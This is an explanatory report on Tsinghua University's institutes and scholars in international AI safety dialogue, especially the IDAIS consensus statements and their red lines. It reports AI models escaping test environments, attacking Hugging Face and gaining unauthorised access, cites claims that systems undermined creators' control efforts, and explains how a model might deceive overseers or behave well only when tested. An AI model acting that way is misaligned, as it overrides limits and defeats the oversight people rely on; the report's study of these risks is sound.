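# Tsinghua University's institutes and scholars in international AI safety dialogue

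## Which Tsinghua institutes and people take part, and in what kind of dialogue?

In recent years, a small group of scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one of China's leading science and engineering schools, has repeatedly taken part in international talks about the dangers of advanced AI. Andrew Yao is a theoretical computer scientist, Xue Lan studies public policy, and Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the Chinese search company Baidu before he joined the university. Fu Ying brings experience as a diplomat and former vice minister of foreign affairs.

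Tsinghua's scholars work through separate institutes, most of which the university set up for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. Professors matter in such talks partly because of China's political system. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes Chinese academics as main channels for policy ideas and often as advisers to senior leaders. University presidents are generally Communist Party officials. A Tsinghua scholar at a conference abroad has no mandate to negotiate, but is probably closer to the state than an Oxford scholar would be.

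### Tracks and terms

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track I, governments talk to each other. The AI dialogue that the Chinese and American heads of state agreed to launch when they met in Beijing in May 2026 is a Track I dialogue. Track II brings together private experts from different countries, without government negotiators, in the hope that their conclusions will inform governments. In Track 1.5, officials join the experts informally.

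Most of the dialogue that Tsinghua's people take part in is Track II, or unofficial. The clearest example is a series on AI and international security that CISS, the university's foreign policy centre, has run with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019. The series had held 14 rounds as of 2026, according to CISS's *Reports*.

United Nations meetings and government summits don't fit the scheme well, because states convene them and scholars attend as speakers, advisers or hosts of side events. A delegation may take part in both official meetings and Track II dialogues on the same trip. In June 2026 a Tsinghua group spent five days in Geneva, where it joined UN consultations on military AI and held Track II dialogues (CISS, 2026).

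Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Much of the worry about them concerns loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies risks from advanced AI and often tests systems for them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), followed in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions, with Tsinghua at its centre.

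The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Singer and colleagues write "safety/security" when they describe Chinese rules. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires safety/security evaluations, but mainly to keep politically sensitive content out of the systems' output. A call for AI *anquan* in a Chinese text may therefore refer to preventing loss of control, to censorship, or to both.

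### The institutes

| Institute | Head | Type of work | Usual forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) | Xue Lan | Policy research | UN side events and its own international forum |
| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Da Wei, director; Fu Ying, founding chair | Foreign and security policy | Track II talks, especially with Brookings |
| Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) | Andrew Yao | Computer science, quantum information, AI | Scientists' dialogues, through Yao |
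| College of AI | Andrew Yao | AI research and training | Scientists' dialogues, through Yao |
| Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) | Zhang Ya-Qin | Applied research with companies | Business and international forums, through Zhang |
| Schwarzman College | Xue Lan | One-year master's degree in global affairs | Mainly teaching |

I-AIIG is the only one of the six founded to work on the international governance of AI. Tsinghua approved it in April 2020. According to I-AIIG's *Overview*, it studies theoretical questions and policy needs in global AI governance, and aims to raise the university's influence abroad and give "intellectual support for China's active engagement in this arena". It runs the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, and its partners include Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the Technical University of Munich and two UN agencies. In July 2026 it co-hosted an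 official side event with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

I-AIIG can offer a safety dialogue a venue in China and people who know the rules of several countries and can draft a text. Frontier risk is only part of its work. As one would expect from a group under Xue, it also does public administration research. One paper on its website is about how automated responders affect citizens' willingness to contact their government, and another is about why some governments adopt AI faster than others.

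CISS is older and has a wider brief, with events on trade, the Arctic and regional security as well as AI. *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026), a CISS report, dates the centre's founding to 7 November 2018. CISS states that it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors", and a message from its chairperson says that think tanks are not ivory towers and should serve the Party, the country and the people. A foreign participant can take this as a warning about CISS's independence, but the link to government is also the reason to talk to CISS, since a Track II channel without one would be of little use to either side.

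CISS can also gather people whom foreign AI researchers seldom meet. On 18 May 2026 it held a seminar on frontier AI risks and the room for cooperation between China and the United States. According to CISS's *The 99th Security and Strategy Seminar* (2026), more than ten experts took part, including some from the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army and from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body that evaluates AI models. The meeting was domestic, but it suggests whom CISS can consult about a proposal before or after meeting Americans.

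IIIS's standing, by contrast, rests on science. Tsinghua University established the institute on 30 December 2010 and inaugurated it on 15 January 2011, and IIIS itself gives 2011 as its founding year. Its best-known programme, the Yao Class, is an undergraduate computer science course that began in 2005 and has supplied talent to some of China's leading AI start-ups. IIIS reported in January 2024 that it had trained over 600 undergraduates and 167 doctoral students, and that more than 60 alumni were teaching at leading universities abroad. Its declared fields are computer science, quantum information and AI, with applications from manufacturing to finance, but they do not include safety. IIIS contributes technical authority, a large network of former students and, above all, Yao himself.

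Yao has also led the College of AI since the university founded it in April 2024. The college works on the core theory and architecture of AI and, under the name "AI + X", on its use in other disciplines. A Taiwanese press report, 中时电子报's *清华成立人工智能学院 图灵奖得主姚期智任首任院长* (2024), lists AI safety governance under "AI + X", beside public health, smart vehicles, energy and the environment. So the college, at least on paper, treats safety as a field where AI meets other subjects rather than as part of the core theory. Yao, who also brings foreign colleagues together to discuss the dangers of AI, said at the founding ceremony that China must speed up its breakthroughs in AI to win the initiative in development. The college's declared aim is to help Chinese AI advance faster.

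AIR is the closest of the institutes to business. It was formally established on 1 December 2020, and Xinhua's *Tsinghua University establishes institute for AI industry research* (2020) reported the news three days later. Zhang named transport, healthcare and the Internet of Things as its first areas of application. AIR says its mission is to "fuel the industrial upgrade", with the university and private enterprise both driving innovation. Nothing in this mission suggests a role in talks on catastrophic risk, but AIR can contribute knowledge of how companies turn research into products, including in autonomous driving, where a software failure can kill.

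Some of the same people also act through Schwarzman College and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Schwarzman College teaches global affairs to an international student body. Schwarzman Scholars (2026) announced a class of 150 from 40 countries for 2026–27, and Singer and colleagues put the share from outside China at about 80 percent. The college is not an AI institute, but it regularly brings its dean, Xue Lan, new foreign contacts. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which bears Yao's Chinese given name, Qizhi, has also hosted international meetings on AI safety. According to Singer and colleagues, it co-hosted CnAISDA's debut event in Paris with I-AIIG.

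### The people

Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi in Chinese) is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and other scientists. He comes from Shanghai and grew up in Taiwan. He studied physics at National Taiwan University, then earned doctorates in physics at Harvard and in computer science at the University of Illinois. According to IIIS, he taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. He holds the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Singer and colleagues call him China's only winner of it. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a foreign associate of the US National Academy of Sciences. Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Few people have such standing in both China and the United States, which helps to explain his role in IDAIS.

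Xue Lan also spent his early career in America. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to Tsinghua in 1996, according to the World Economic Forum's *Xue Lan*. From 2000 to 2018 he helped lead the School of Public Policy and Management, eventually as dean. Schwarzman Scholars (2018) announced his move to Schwarzman College in September 2018.

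Xue is still dean of both Schwarzman College and I-AIIG. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026) lists both posts, as does the editors' introduction to Xue (2026), *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, a speech published in Chinese in July 2026. Some English biographies call him "director" of I-AIIG, but this is a difference in translation. Caixin's bilingual profile, *Xue Lan 薛澜*, gives his Chinese title as *yuanzhang* for both posts. He also advises the government, and in 2026 the University of Hong Kong (HKU) still listed him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet.

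Zhang Ya-Qin made his name in business. He spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he ran Microsoft Research Asia and later chaired Microsoft China. As president of Baidu from 2014 to 2019, he oversaw autonomous driving and cloud computing, among other divisions, and he founded AIR the year after he left. He also sits on the boards of four public companies, according to AIR's *Ya-Qin Zhang*. His business experience is useful in discussing what AI developers will accept, but it also gives him a stake in the answer.

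Zhang's present title is less certain than Xue's. His AIR profile calls him "Founding Dean", a phrase that universities often use for someone who has handed over the post. But AIR (2025) called him "Dean" in June 2025, and World Economic Forum's *Ya-Qin Zhang* dates his deanship "2020-now". He probably founded the institute and still heads it. The 2025 notice marked his Chinese Government Friendship Award, which Beijing gives to foreign experts. He is also a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, so China officially classes one of the most prominent "Chinese" participants in these dialogues as a foreigner.

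Fu Ying joined the foreign ministry in 1978 and worked for many years on Asian affairs. CISS's *FU Ying* lists time with the UN peacekeeping mission in Cambodia in 1992. She was later ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, became vice minister, and then chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She brings long experience of explaining Chinese policy to Western audiences, but has no technical background in AI comparable to Yao's or Zhang's.

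Sources differ on her role at CISS. Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that she leads the centre, and an October 2026 notice in CISS's *Events* calls her its "Director". CISS's staff list names Da Wei, a professor of international relations, as director. The author's note to Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* calls her "Founding Chair", which matches her CISS biography. The staff list is the better guide to who runs the centre day to day.

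A second tier of people below these four does much of the routine work. Liang Zheng, a vice dean of I-AIIG, often represents it in public. In April 2026, as I-AIIG reported, he led its delegation to a robotics company, and in August he spoke on AI ethics to more than 300 young competitors from around the world.

Xiao Qian has the more unusual career. From 2003 to 2014 she served in the foreign ministry and in the embassies in Russia and the United Kingdom, and in 2015 she joined the staff of the legislature's Foreign Affairs Committee. Fu, a former ambassador in London, chaired that committee. According to I-AIIG's *XIAO Qian*, she also organised several series of US-China expert talks at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. She came to Tsinghua in January 2019 to help build up CISS and later I-AIIG. Track II meetings depend on someone who knows how to arrange them, and Xiao had experience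 arranging them before AI was the subject.

Xu Wei, a professor of AI at Tsinghua, plays a more marginal role. Liu Chao Lab's *Professor Chao Liu Joins the International Research Network on AI Development* lists him as a member of a research network on AI governance, whose advisory committee includes Xue Lan. The network is called "AIR Net" for short, but has no evident connection with Zhang's AIR.

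### How the institutes interlock

Some of the institutes share leaders. Yao heads both IIIS and the College of AI, and Xue heads both I-AIIG and Schwarzman College. Xiao Qian is vice dean of I-AIIG and deputy director of CISS, and also runs the university's Office of International Affairs. Her roles at I-AIIG and CISS matter most for the dialogues because they link the institute that studies AI governance to the centre that holds talks with American security experts. She moderated CISS's seminar on frontier risk in May 2026.

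The institutes are also linked, more loosely, through committees. Yao chairs I-AIIG's academic committee, and I-AIIG's *Academic Committee* lists Zhang Ya-Qin as a member, so the heads of the computer science school and the industry institute are both on the policy institute's committee. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about loss of control, is also a member. Xue belongs to a CISS committee whose other members include Yao Yunzhu, a senior adviser at the China Association of Military Science. Caixin's 2024 profile also describes Xue as a non-resident senior fellow at Brookings, which is CISS's partner in its longest-running AI dialogue.

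Committee seats like these are weak evidence of joint work. Academic committees at many universities meet rarely, and their members contribute their names more than their time, so neither Russell's seat nor Zhang's proves that they shape what I-AIIG writes. The seats do show who can contact whom. I-AIIG is the best connected by that measure, with a formal tie to the head of every other institute in the table except Da Wei, whom it reaches through Xiao. AIR is the least connected, since its only visible link to the policy institutes is Zhang.

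## What have Tsinghua scientists done in the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

Stuart Russell's seat on an I-AIIG committee may be nominal, but in 2023 he started IDAIS with two of Tsinghua's deans, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, and with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal. The group had met five times by April 2026. Each meeting ended with a joint statement, which participants signed by name.

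### Organisers and method

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, dates it to 18–20 October 2023. The participants released their statement at the end of that month, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, places the scientists' first meeting at Bletchley, apparently confusing the two names.

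According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023), the non-profit AI safety organisation FAR.AI organised and ran the meeting. Its partners were the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley. No Tsinghua institute was among the organisers. It is hard to tell from outside what Yao and Zhang did as conveners, but having their names on the invitation presumably made it easier for other Chinese scientists to accept.

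Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the first meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) to run the series, according to the FAR.AI page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. SAIF began as a project inside FAR.AI. By May 2025 it had become an independent American non-profit, FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for IDAIS, of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. SAIF says it takes no money from corporate AI labs.

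A Western non-profit runs the series, and local institutions co-host the meetings. One co-host in Shanghai was the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao. This is the closest Tsinghua has come to hosting a meeting.

The meetings last two to four days. In Beijing, the participants spent the first day presenting research and comparing possible rules, and turned the discussion into a statement. The next day they presented it to officials and company heads. The Venice statement drew on sessions about early-warning thresholds, safety institutes and verification, according to Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). The London participants drafted and signed their statement within three days. It contains twelve sets of recommendations, so the organisers may well have brought a draft.

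### Oxford, October 2023

The participants in the first meeting issued a statement calling for coordinated global action to keep "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from endangering humanity. Its 19 signatories included Yao and Zhang. The signatories warned that malicious users could easily get round developers' safety filters, and that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether.

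CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement in English and Chinese. The most alarming claim in the English version is that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but the Chinese version uses *jiang* ("will") instead of "may". Perhaps a translator made the change and nobody noticed, but Yao and Zhang still signed a Chinese text that is blunter than the English one.

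The signatories wanted governments to require registration of all models above a certain capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. If a system crossed a clear red line, its operators would have to immediately shut down the system and all its copies. The signatories didn't define those lines. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

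### Beijing, March 2024

SAIF and the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute, hosted the second meeting on 10–11 March 2024. Xue Lan and Fu Ying joined Yao and Zhang in signing IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), as did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The statement supplied the missing definitions by proposing five red lines, and it described the list as incomplete.

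Under the first, an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. A system that can copy itself to other computers is hard to switch off, and one that improves itself may gain abilities it didn't have when it was tested. A company may still use AI to help build its next model if people approve and assist, but the signatories did not specify how much assistance is required.

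The line on power seeking forbids actions that "unduly increase" a system's power and influence. It is the vaguest of the five because a tester would first have to decide how much influence is appropriate for, say, a program that manages a company's purchasing.

The rule on weapons is that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Here testers at least know to measure how much better people do with the system than without it.

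The line on cyberattacks rules out any system that could autonomously carry out attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. Those lines depend on this one, because a test is of little use if the system can fake the result.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system is able to do, so a developer could not meet them by showing that its model had behaved well so far. Some systems may already have crossed the cyberattack line. In April 2026 the London signatories wrote that some frontier systems could carry out offensive cyber operations that once took specialists weeks. They asked for tests and limits on access, although the Oxford signatories had wanted immediate shutdown for any system that crossed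 a red line.

To enforce the red lines, the Beijing signatories proposed that governments register large models and training runs and adopt globally aligned rules. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether its rules passed an international audit. Developers would have to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems were safe. The signatories also repeated the call for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

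On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). FAR.AI was SAIF's parent organisation at the time and named none of the officials, so this is weak evidence of official support.

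### Venice, September 2024

At the third meeting, on 5–8 September 2024, the participants shifted their focus from setting limits on AI to proposing what states should build. SAIF held the meeting with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, at the institute's house in Venice. Yao, Xue and Fu signed again. Two more signatories held Tsinghua posts: Tang Jie, a computer science professor who was also chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu, and He Tianxing, an assistant professor at IIIS. Zhang Ya-Qin attended, but only some of the published lists include him as a signatory.

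The central idea was that AI safety is a "global public good", something that benefits every country but that no country will provide enough of on its own. The signatories made three main recommendations, which Gardels reproduces in full.

They first asked states to create an international body that would bring national AI safety authorities together. It would ensure that every state adopted at least model registration, disclosure, and "tripwires" that trigger action when a model shows a dangerous capability. Later it could set standards for verification. States could enforce these against each other with rewards and penalties, including limits on market access.

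At home, states should make developers prove that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Limited testing would be enough for systems below an early-warning threshold, but developers of systems above it would submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the probability of harm is low, as engineers do for other dangerous technologies. States could then require independent experts to approve the case before any further training or release. They should also order audits by outsiders with access to a developer's staff, systems and records, and build up monitoring after release. One unusual suggestion was to give AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers have.

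The last recommendation was for global funds to support independent safety and verification research, which should eventually grow to a third of AI research and development. Verification methods would let one state check another's claims, for instance about a large training run, without learning its secrets. A treaty between rivals who don't trust each other would probably need such methods.

The two earlier statements were already agreements between scientists of East and West, although Gardels, who co-founded the Berggruen Institute, calls the Venice statement the first consensus of its kind. Futurism criticized the Venice statement as relatively vague about what the risks are and how they might come about. The signatories did refer back to the Beijing red lines, but readers of the Venice text alone would learn little about the danger its proposals are meant to address.

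### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth statement was more concrete on that point. SAIF, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory hosted the meeting on 22–25 July 2025, just before Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* calls the statement the "Shanghai Consensus" in its *Special Edition* on the conference. Six people from Tsinghua signed it: Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu, He Tianxing and Xu Wei, who is listed as a vice dean of IIIS.

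The signatories focused on deception, which had been one of the five red lines in Beijing. They stated that some AI systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control, and they described examples.

SAIF summarised the scientists' three requests in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They asked governments to require safety assurance from developers, including monitoring before and after release. They asked the international community to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also asked researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, rather than adding safety at the end. Afterwards, the scientists again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

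### London, April 2026

SAIF and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Yao and Zhang signed the London Declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories asked states to recognise a "common threat" from the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse capabilities, and commit to preventing it. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility.

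Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the text, in which the signatories predict that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They define non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. These actors could then attempt attacks that once required a state's resources, such as shutting down hospitals, water supplies or the electricity grid.

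The signatories based the forecast on what frontier systems could already do. They wrote that these systems complete coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They said preparation had lagged so far behind that some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could still keep it from becoming society-wide.

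The forecast ends in April 2027. It gives no probability, and "certain" capabilities could mean many or only one or two, so people may disagree over whether it came true. Events in the first six months supported its claim about what the systems can do. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that in July two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for storing and sharing code. Anthropic later found that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. These incidents are poor evidence for the claim about unskilled attackers, because the models belonged to leading companies and no criminal was using them.

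Against cyberattacks the signatories listed six priorities:

- Governments should harden critical infrastructure.
- Leading AI countries should each build their own capacity to test frontier systems for offensive capabilities.
- Governments and developers should agree on thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where needed, a delay. A "legal compact" should fix these, since voluntary commitments alone won't do.
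- Developers should let verified defenders use the strongest systems first, and check the identity of later users.
- Governments should share information about threats with industry and across borders, and developers could work with Interpol.
- Public money should go into long-term repairs, such as replacing old systems and rewriting code in safer programming languages.

The signatories treated biological misuse as the next danger, following the same pattern on a slower timeline. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Hands-on laboratory work is still hard for a beginner with good instructions, and here the signatories claimed less, writing that as of mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with "some steps".

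Many of the biological recommendations concern access. The signatories said that only vetted users should get the most dangerous capabilities and datasets until better defences exist. They called it an immediate priority to require makers of DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their orders. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, they saw few options, mainly filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. This is a demanding request for China, where several leading developers release open-weight models.

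The official Chinese translation again differs from the English. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English text, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. Neither text explains its figures, and they are best read as rhetoric.

### How the emphasis moved

The first statements were mainly about AI systems escaping human control. Three of the five Beijing red lines, on replication, power seeking and deception, concern what a system might do against its makers' wishes, and the Shanghai participants made that their main subject. The London statement treats people using AI to attack others as the main danger and mentions loss of control only near the end, among future risks.

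The London text also omits the word "existential", which the signatories used to describe risk in Oxford and Beijing. It drops the demand for a third of research budgets, made at each of the first three meetings, and instead proposes measures that a ministry could begin within a month, such as order screening and early access for defenders.

One reason for the change is that the cyber threat had become real in the meantime. Another is probably that the Chinese and US governments can agree on opposing terrorists and criminals. The London text's focus on *non-state* actors leaves aside what the two governments might do to each other with the same tools, whereas the Beijing line on cyberattacks made no exception for states. This makes the London text easier for governments to accept, but it omits a large part of the cyber problem.

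### The Chinese signatories

Using the lists in CHAI and IDAIS, the table counts signatories who hold a post in mainland China, grouped by institution. Anyone with a Tsinghua post counts for Tsinghua, and the others count under the first institution listed for them.

| Institution | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
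| Beijing Academy of AI | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Peking University | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fudan University | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Companies and others | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| **All China-based signatories** | **4** | **13** | **12** | **15** |
| **Tsinghua's share** | **50%** | **31%** | **50%** | **40%** |

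Tsinghua scientists provided 18 of the 44 Chinese signatures over the four meetings, three times as many as those from BAAI, the next institution. At least two Tsinghua scientists, Yao and Zhang, signed in London.

The counting rule favours Tsinghua. The six people it counts at Venice include Fu, who appears on the lists without any affiliation and counts because she is founding chair of CISS; Tang and He, who each have a second employer; and Zhang Ya-Qin, whose signature is in doubt. Without these four, Tsinghua would have only Yao and Xue, or two of eleven. Tsinghua's participation has been continuous under any way of counting. Yao is the only person based in China who has certainly signed all five statements, and Xue and Fu signed three in a row from Beijing on.

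### What a signature is worth

The statements are addressed to governments and developers. Each signatory publicly agrees to the wording of that statement alone, and the signature doesn't bind their employer. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement without obliging either company to spend a third of its research budget on safety. Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at Singapore's media and technology regulator, signed in Venice without committing Singapore.

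Attending a meeting does not mean signing its consensus text. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the meeting that his laboratory co-hosted, but he is not on the list of signatories, although two of his researchers are. A consensus text shows only the minimum that all its signatories would accept. Some may hold much stronger views, and some may care about only one of its recommendations.

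One objection to these statements is that they bind nobody, and the events of 2026 support it. In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, according to El Cronista's *UN*. In October about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting, as bdnews24 reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Both had signed a request for an international body in Venice two years earlier.

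Gardels answers the objection by pointing to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. He credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those treaties took years and needed governments that wanted them. IDAIS is three years old, which is too young to compare its results with those of Pugwash, so for now its effect has to be judged by smaller signs of influence.

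The most direct trace of the dialogues is in ITU's 2025 report on AI governance, which cites both the Oxford and the Beijing statements, so the texts have at least reached the UN's technical staff. The idea of red lines has also spread to a wider campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* counts Nobel laureates and former heads of state among its supporters. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* includes Tang Jie and two other people who had signed IDAIS statements. The campaign and the dialogues therefore share people as well as ideas, but these signatories are private citizens petitioning governments.

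Other parallels are weaker. In August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks "in the coming months", much as the London signatories had in April. By then the companies had their own incidents to learn from. At the 2026 World AI Forum Xi Jinping called for constantly refining measures to "forestall loss of control", for a global governance framework based on consensus, and for early-warning systems, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Venice signatories had asked for early-warning thresholds, but Chinese officials use the same term for floods and epidemics, and Xi could have heard the argument from many people.

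The closest parallel in China is a set of AI safety commitments for Chinese companies, which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) released with Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai meeting ended. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported that the new version added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier AI risks to commitments from December 2024. Two CAICT staff members had just signed the Shanghai statement, and Yao, Hinton and Bengio attended the session where CAICT presented the commitments. But CAICT can hardly have written them overnight. More likely, the same people had been working on both texts for months, in which case the dialogue may have shaped the commitments or merely drawn on the same discussions.

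## What do the leading Tsinghua scholars say about AI risk, and which other statements have they signed?

In their own speeches, articles and interviews, Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu worry about different things. Yao has said that AI will wipe people out if they do nothing about it. Zhang, who has signed nearly all the same IDAIS statements as Yao, is confident that people can control AI.

### Andrew Yao

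At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao said that humans had suddenly found a way to create "a new species" many times more powerful than themselves. Singer and colleagues quote his warning that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

Yao was certain only about what would happen if nobody acted. He didn't say how likely people were to act in time, and he gave no date. He said the destruction might come from the nature of the computer or from malicious people, which would need different defences. Controlling who may use a model can stop a terrorist, but it does little against a system that resists its own makers. According to TIME's *Andrew Yao* (2024), he was vocal about future systems that might carry out cyberattacks on their own or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Both are among the red lines he had signed in Beijing that March.

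In June 2025 Yao said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", according to a newspaper report quoted by MIRI, a Californian institute that campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. He also called for attention to "existential risks". MIRI has an interest in finding Chinese scientists who agree with it, but the remark about deception fits the statement on deceptive AI that Yao signed in Shanghai a month later. People who give such warnings usually reason that a system may be more likely to achieve its goal if it misleads overseers who would otherwise stop or change it, and that a more intelligent system can better work out what its overseers want to see.

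Yao's most distinctive argument comes from his own field. Jin (2025), in *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, reports him as saying that AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantees. Yao won the Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, where researchers prove how algorithms will behave. For example, they can prove that a sorting program will put a list of any length in order, and how many steps it will need at worst. Cryptographers can often show that breaking a code would require solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

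Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers test the model on many cases and hope it behaves the same way in the others. Yao called safety governance "a long-term, systematic and theoretical work", according to a news digest, *The AGI era is coming faster than we imagine* (2025). He also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was arriving sooner than expected. If both are true, AGI may well arrive before the theory does. Even so, he told Jin that people everywhere could enjoy better lives if safety governance worked well.

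In July 2026, Yao listed three risks at a closed-door meeting in Shanghai: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". The summary in I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) does not define them. Long-horizon loss of control probably refers to AI agents that work through long chains of steps with little supervision, so that a small deviation can grow before anyone notices. It could also mean that people gradually lose control over many years. Cognitive erosion is presumably a decline in people's ability to think for themselves as they leave more thinking to machines. It is a much less dramatic worry than elimination, and it could happen without a hostile machine or a criminal user.

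He proposed more openness about safety work, with shared standards, open methods and evaluations that others can reproduce. He also presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. If a Chinese and an American laboratory can run the same test on a model and get the same result, neither has to rely on the other's claims. But tests can only find faults, and a deceptive model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Shared evaluations are useful now, and Yao may see them as a stopgap, but they don't provide the guarantees he said were missing.

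### Zhang Ya-Qin

In May 2023, Zhang said that nations must put AI safety and responsibility above all technical and industrial advances, according to *AI safety and responsibility above all else* (2023), a report by CGTN, China's international state broadcaster. He has since become more specific about where he expects trouble, and more optimistic.

Zhang's best-known proposal is that developers should spend 10 percent of their funds on studying risk. He made it on 24 March 2024 at the China Development Forum, an annual meeting of officials, economists and company heads in Beijing. According to Yicai Global, a Chinese business news service, he explained that the risk was manageable for the moment, while most models were still limited to the virtual world, where they produce errors and false information. He expected it to grow rapidly once software merged with robots, drones and even the human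 brain, and again once economic, financial and military systems relied on AI.

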